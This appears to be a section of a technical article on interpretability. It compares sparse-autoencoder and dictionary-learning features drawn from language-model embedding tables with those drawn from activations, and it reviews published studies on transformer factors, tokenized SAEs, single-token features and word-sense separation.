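GPT-2's embedding table has about 50,000 vectors, so anyone can check a feature against all of them and compute its precision and coverage exactly once someone has settled the list of concepts. The number of activations grows with the amount of text, and a billion tokens produce a billion vectors at every layer. Researchers usually judge an activation feature by its strongest few dozen examples in a sample, and its precision and coverage are estimates that depend on that sample.

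The embedding table also combines a word's senses in one vector, while activations vary with the sentence. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) decompose the vector for "apple" into strengths of 0.22 on the "mobile&IT" feature, 0.16 on "fruit", 0.11 on "organism" and 0.09 on "dessert", with 0.42 left for everything else. This vector includes both the fruit and the company, whatever sentence the word appears in. Someone checking a "fruit" feature in the table has to accept "apple" as correct, because the table has no separate occurrence about laptops to count against it. The check can be stricter with activations, because each occurrence can be judged separately. If a "fruit" feature is active on eight occurrences of "apple", six about fruit and two about laptops, its precision on those occurrences is 75%.

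GPT-2's activations for a word depend only on that word and the text before it, while BERT's also depend on the text after it. In "The bank was steep and muddy", GPT-2 computes its activations for "bank" without using "steep", so a finance feature could reasonably be active there. In "We moored the boat and climbed the bank", the boat comes first, so an active finance feature would be an error. A fair test of a GPT-2 feature therefore uses only the text before each occurrence to decide whether the feature should be active.

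### From word features to transformer factors

Yun and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' method for word vectors on BERT. Each of BERT's 12 layers adds its result to the vector it receives, so a direction present at the start can persist to the end. They therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They called its features "transformer factors" and averaged each factor's 1,000 largest strengths at every layer to find where it was strongest.

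Factors that peaked in early layers mostly stood for single words in a particular sense. For one factor that responds to "left", the top examples at layer 0 mix the verb with the left hand and the left wing of a party. At layer 2 most of them are about leaving, and by layer 4 all of them are verbs. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with part-of-speech labels. A simple classifier using only the factor's strength at layer 4 identified the verb "left" with an F1 score of 96.5%. A BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3%, but that model has to label every word, not just "left". The test also concerns grammar more than meaning, and the examples printed for "leaving, exiting" include other senses of the verb, such as a man who left everything to his son and a story left unfinished.

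Factors that peaked in later layers responded to patterns spread over several words. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 examples fitted that pattern at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to runs of adjectives. Its strength was 9.5 on a review calling an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". It fell to 8.2 when Yun and colleagues made the adjectives negative, to 5.3 when they masked most of them, and to 0 on an unrelated sentence. The most abstract factors responded to repeated passages and to the openings of biographies.

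An embedding table can't have features like these, because no single word is a repeated passage or a converted measurement.

### Why activations still produce features for single tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and found that many of the features were not mostly about context, even though activations change with context. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens.

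They give two reasons. The first is that a token's activation in a text stays close to its activation without any context. They compared the activations at the end of many texts with those for every token on its own. In more than 20% of cases, the closest match was the text's own last token or a near-identical one. This held at every layer they tested, even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

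The second reason is that some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as common as others in the training text. An SAE is trained to minimize its average error, and reconstructing "told" accurately reduces that error more than representing a rare connection between distant words. Consistent with this, reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens. Features also responded to fewer tokens each in larger SAEs, which would be expected from splitting.

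### Giving each token a vector of its own

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to supply the token's part of the activation separately. Their "tokenized" SAE rebuilds an activation a as

â = W f(a) + b + L(t)

The first two terms are the usual sum of features and offset. The SAE also learns a vector L(t) for each token t, which it looks up whenever that token occurs. L(t) starts as half the activation the model computes for the token alone. The encoder, which calculates the strengths f(a), stays the same.

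At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose.

| Layer of Pythia 1.4B | Ordinary top-k SAE | Tokenized top-k SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

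These Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, which is too few. The tokenized versions are also much bigger. For GPT-2, the extra vectors contain about 39 million numbers, compared with about 19 million in the rest of the SAE. The two researchers' forum post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports that the tokenized versions have more dead features, 10% to 50% of the total in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2.

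To compare feature quality, human raters scored 20 features from each SAE without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They rated consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions) and complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard, tokenized | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, tokenized | 4.2 | 3.0 |

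Consistency, which is closer to purity than complexity is, rose for one design and fell slightly for the other. Complexity rose clearly for both. Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary because there were so few features. The remaining features probably describe more context, but they may or may not be purer.

The learned vectors L(t) are fixed, one per token, so together they form what the post calls an "intermediate embedding table". Dictionary learning for word vectors would work on this table too, and the resulting dictionary could describe what the model represents about "apple" at layer 8 regardless of the sentence it appears in.

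### How common single-token features are

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, from July 2026, covers 3.9 million features from published SAEs for six models. It identifies single-token features partly by lexical purity, the share of a feature's 20 strongest tokens that are one token and its variants. The other measurement is

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two largest strengths. A feature qualifies if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its lexical purity is at least 0.6 and its main token is a complete word. A feature for "triangle" has a gap ratio of 0.51 and a lexical purity of 0.91. The invented hospital feature fails both numerical tests. Its gap ratio is (9 − 8)/9 = 0.11, and its lexical purity is 1/20 because its ten words are all different.

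In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualify, which is 0.12% of the features across all 12 layers. Of these, 331 are in layer 0, where they make up 1.35% of the features. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. Each SAE is trained on the activations entering its layer, and for layer 0 these are the token's vector from the embedding table plus a vector for its position. So about nine in ten of the qualifying features come from an SAE trained on something very close to the embedding table.

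Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35% to 45% is for the same set of SAEs, so the result depends heavily on how a single-token feature is defined. Under the strict thresholds, one of the 24,576 features at layer 8 is single-token, but Dooms and Wilhelm labelled nine of the first 21 features in that layer's SAE as single-token, including ones for "told", "example" and "recipe". The gap ratio may explain much of the difference. As written, it compares the two largest strengths even if both belong to the same word, so a feature equally strong on every "told" would score close to zero.

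The paper compares three families of SAEs: GemmaScope for Google's Gemma models (grouped with the GPT-2 SAEs), LlamaScope for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and community-made BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma. A conversion step had altered the strengths in LlamaScope, so the thresholds above found almost no such features there. By those thresholds, the features are 46 times as common in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope for models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

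For this reason the researchers also used a second method, which ignores strengths and compares each feature's direction with the embedding table. A feature qualifies if its direction is clearly closer to one token's vector than to any other. This method selects 0.55% of the features in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% of those in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The two shares differ by a factor of two, compared with 46 under the first method.

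The second method is also flawed. It accepts only features in the top 1% of their layer, so it can't find more than 1% however common such features are. The paper reports shares from 0.92% to 0.99% for six SAE designs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and concludes that the design makes little difference there. Those shares are too close to the 1% limit to support that conclusion.

### What happens when they are removed

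The researchers then removed features found by the second method. Wherever a feature was active in the test texts, they subtracted its strength times its direction and let the model continue. They measured how much this changed the model's score for the feature's token as the next token, and compared that change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. In the table, "later layers affected" is the number of layers where removal significantly changed the token's score as read from at least one later layer. "Rank kept" is the share of features whose token stayed within twice its earlier rank in a readout at the same layer.

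| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Later layers affected | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
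| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

Removing the features significantly lowered the token's score in 178 of the 208 layers. The direct effect grew with depth. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing features from early layers disturbed the layers after them more than removing features from late layers did.

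The paper describes LlamaScope features as locally redundant, meaning that other features make up for a missing one. But the table can't show whether this redundancy comes from the SAE family or the model, because no model has both LlamaScope and another family. LlamaScope's larger score drops also complicate the claim. The median drop was 0.37 on Llama, compared with 0.0024 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, so a token can keep its rank while its score falls a lot.

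Comparisons within a single model are more reliable. In 627 matched cases from the two smaller Gemma models, removing BatchTopK features disturbed later layers nearly twice as much as removing GemmaScope features for the same tokens. The two families use different rules to decide which features are active, but when the researchers varied only that rule, in SAEs for one layer, the difference reversed. They suspect the original difference came from other parts of the training, such as the data or dictionary size.

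The choice of score also matters. The researchers measured the model's score for "park" at occurrences of "park", where the model is predicting the next word, which is rarely "park" again. A feature that points towards the vector for "park" may raise that score almost automatically, so removing the feature lowers it. The researchers tested this with control features pointing in similar directions, and removing single-token features still caused a larger drop in eight of nine comparisons. However, few controls were close matches, particularly for Llama. The experiment supports the claim that these features carry a token's identity through the model, but it doesn't test whether the model needs them to process the token's meaning.

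### Lexical purity and purity of concept

One of the single-token features shown in the paper is for "Parks". Its top activations are "parks, Park, parking, Recreation", and its lexical purity is 0.64. The program groups words that share a stem, so "parking" presumably raises the score and "Recreation" lowers it. A score for the concept of a public park should instead rise with "Recreation" and fall with "parking".

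The factors found by Yun and colleagues show the same conflict. One is for the noun "light", defined as "the natural agent that stimulates sight". All 15 examples in the appendix contain the word, so its lexical purity there is perfect. But the word's sense varies among them, as in a light-brown Volkswagen, pirates shown in a sympathetic light, light horsemen and a light-industrial building. Another factor covers plants, and its examples mention trees, plants and tree trunks, so its lexical purity is lower, but it is much closer to a single concept.

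Lexical purity is still useful for finding features that represent only a word. In an embedding table, where each token appears only once, it has the same problem that top-20 agreement had with the days of the week. A feature active on only eight forms of "park" would score 40% (8 of 20) and fail the 60% threshold. Dividing by the number of active tokens, up to 20, would raise the score to 100%. That score still would not distinguish between senses, because the vector for "park" also represents the surname.

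### Whether different senses activate different features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, test whether SAE features distinguish a word's senses. They use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same sense in both sentences, as with an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the senses differ, as with outer space and the space between the teeth. For each pair, they check whether the word's strongest feature is the same in both sentences. Ideally, the feature changes exactly when the sense does.

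The table shows their results for published SAEs. The first row is a calculation for an embedding table, where the word always has the same vector and so the same strongest feature.

| Vectors | Same sense, same feature | Different senses, different features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any embedding table | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% | 73% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% | 59% |
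| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% | 60% |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature carries some information about a word's sense. It is the same for 94% of pairs where the word has one sense and 62% of pairs where it has two. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures are 74% and 70%, so the strongest feature carries almost no information about sense, and the F1 score is lower than that of an embedding table, which can't distinguish senses at all.

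Minegishi and colleagues also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as they increased the number of features from eight to 64 times the number of coordinates, then levelled off. SAEs with a standard encoder had an F1 of 76%, ahead of newer designs that improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A version of one newer design, JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero, had an F1 of 67% because it gave both members of nearly every pair the same strongest feature, as an embedding table would. The SAEs in this comparison had hundreds of active features per token, compared with 30 in the top-k SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained on GPT-2, so the ranking may not hold for sparser SAEs.

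The test's main weakness is that it uses only the strongest feature. An SAE with a strong feature for the token "space" and weaker ones for its senses would fail, even though its features separate the senses well. Minegishi and colleagues recognize that the strongest feature may reflect something other than meaning, and they suggest comparing the strengths of all the features.

Their own examples, which list the tokens that the strongest feature makes more likely, show how this can happen. For outer space, these include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for the gap between the teeth, "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". For a ball where people dance, the first two are "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so that feature seems to be about the letters "ball".

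Different senses of a word also got different features more often from about layer 6 onwards, which Minegishi and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers separate senses better. Yun and colleagues' factor for "left" also supports this. But features picked at random would differ between senses nearly 100% of the time, and reconstruction error also rose in the deeper layers, so noisier features may account for part of the increase.

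### Which vectors for which question

Word2vec and GloVe offer only an embedding table, so the choice arises only for language models. A language model's embedding table suits questions about the vocabulary, such as which words the model groups together before processing any context, and work that needs exact coverage. Questions about word senses, phrases or how a model uses a concept require activations, preferably from several layers. If single-token features crowd out the features of interest, a tokenized SAE is worth trying.

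Finding a pure "medical" feature in the embedding table doesn't mean that later layers use the same direction. The July 2026 paper matched GPT-2's layer 0 features, which come almost directly from the table, with those of layer 1. About 87% had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, compared with only 16% between layers 1 and 2. Separately trained SAEs always differ somewhat, but that applies to both comparisons, so most of the gap probably reflects a real change in the first layer.

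A mixed feature in the embedding table is equally poor evidence that the model confuses two concepts. For example, the factor for "left" was mixed at layer 0 but nearly separated the verb from the other uses by layer 4.

Suppose someone finds a clean feature for river banks at layer 6. The table's vector for "bank" may already contain a river component, or the model may have computed the sense from nearby words such as "boat" and "moored". One can check the table by solving for the feature strengths of "bank" in a dictionary learned from it and seeing whether a feature shared with "shore" and "river" has a nonzero strength.
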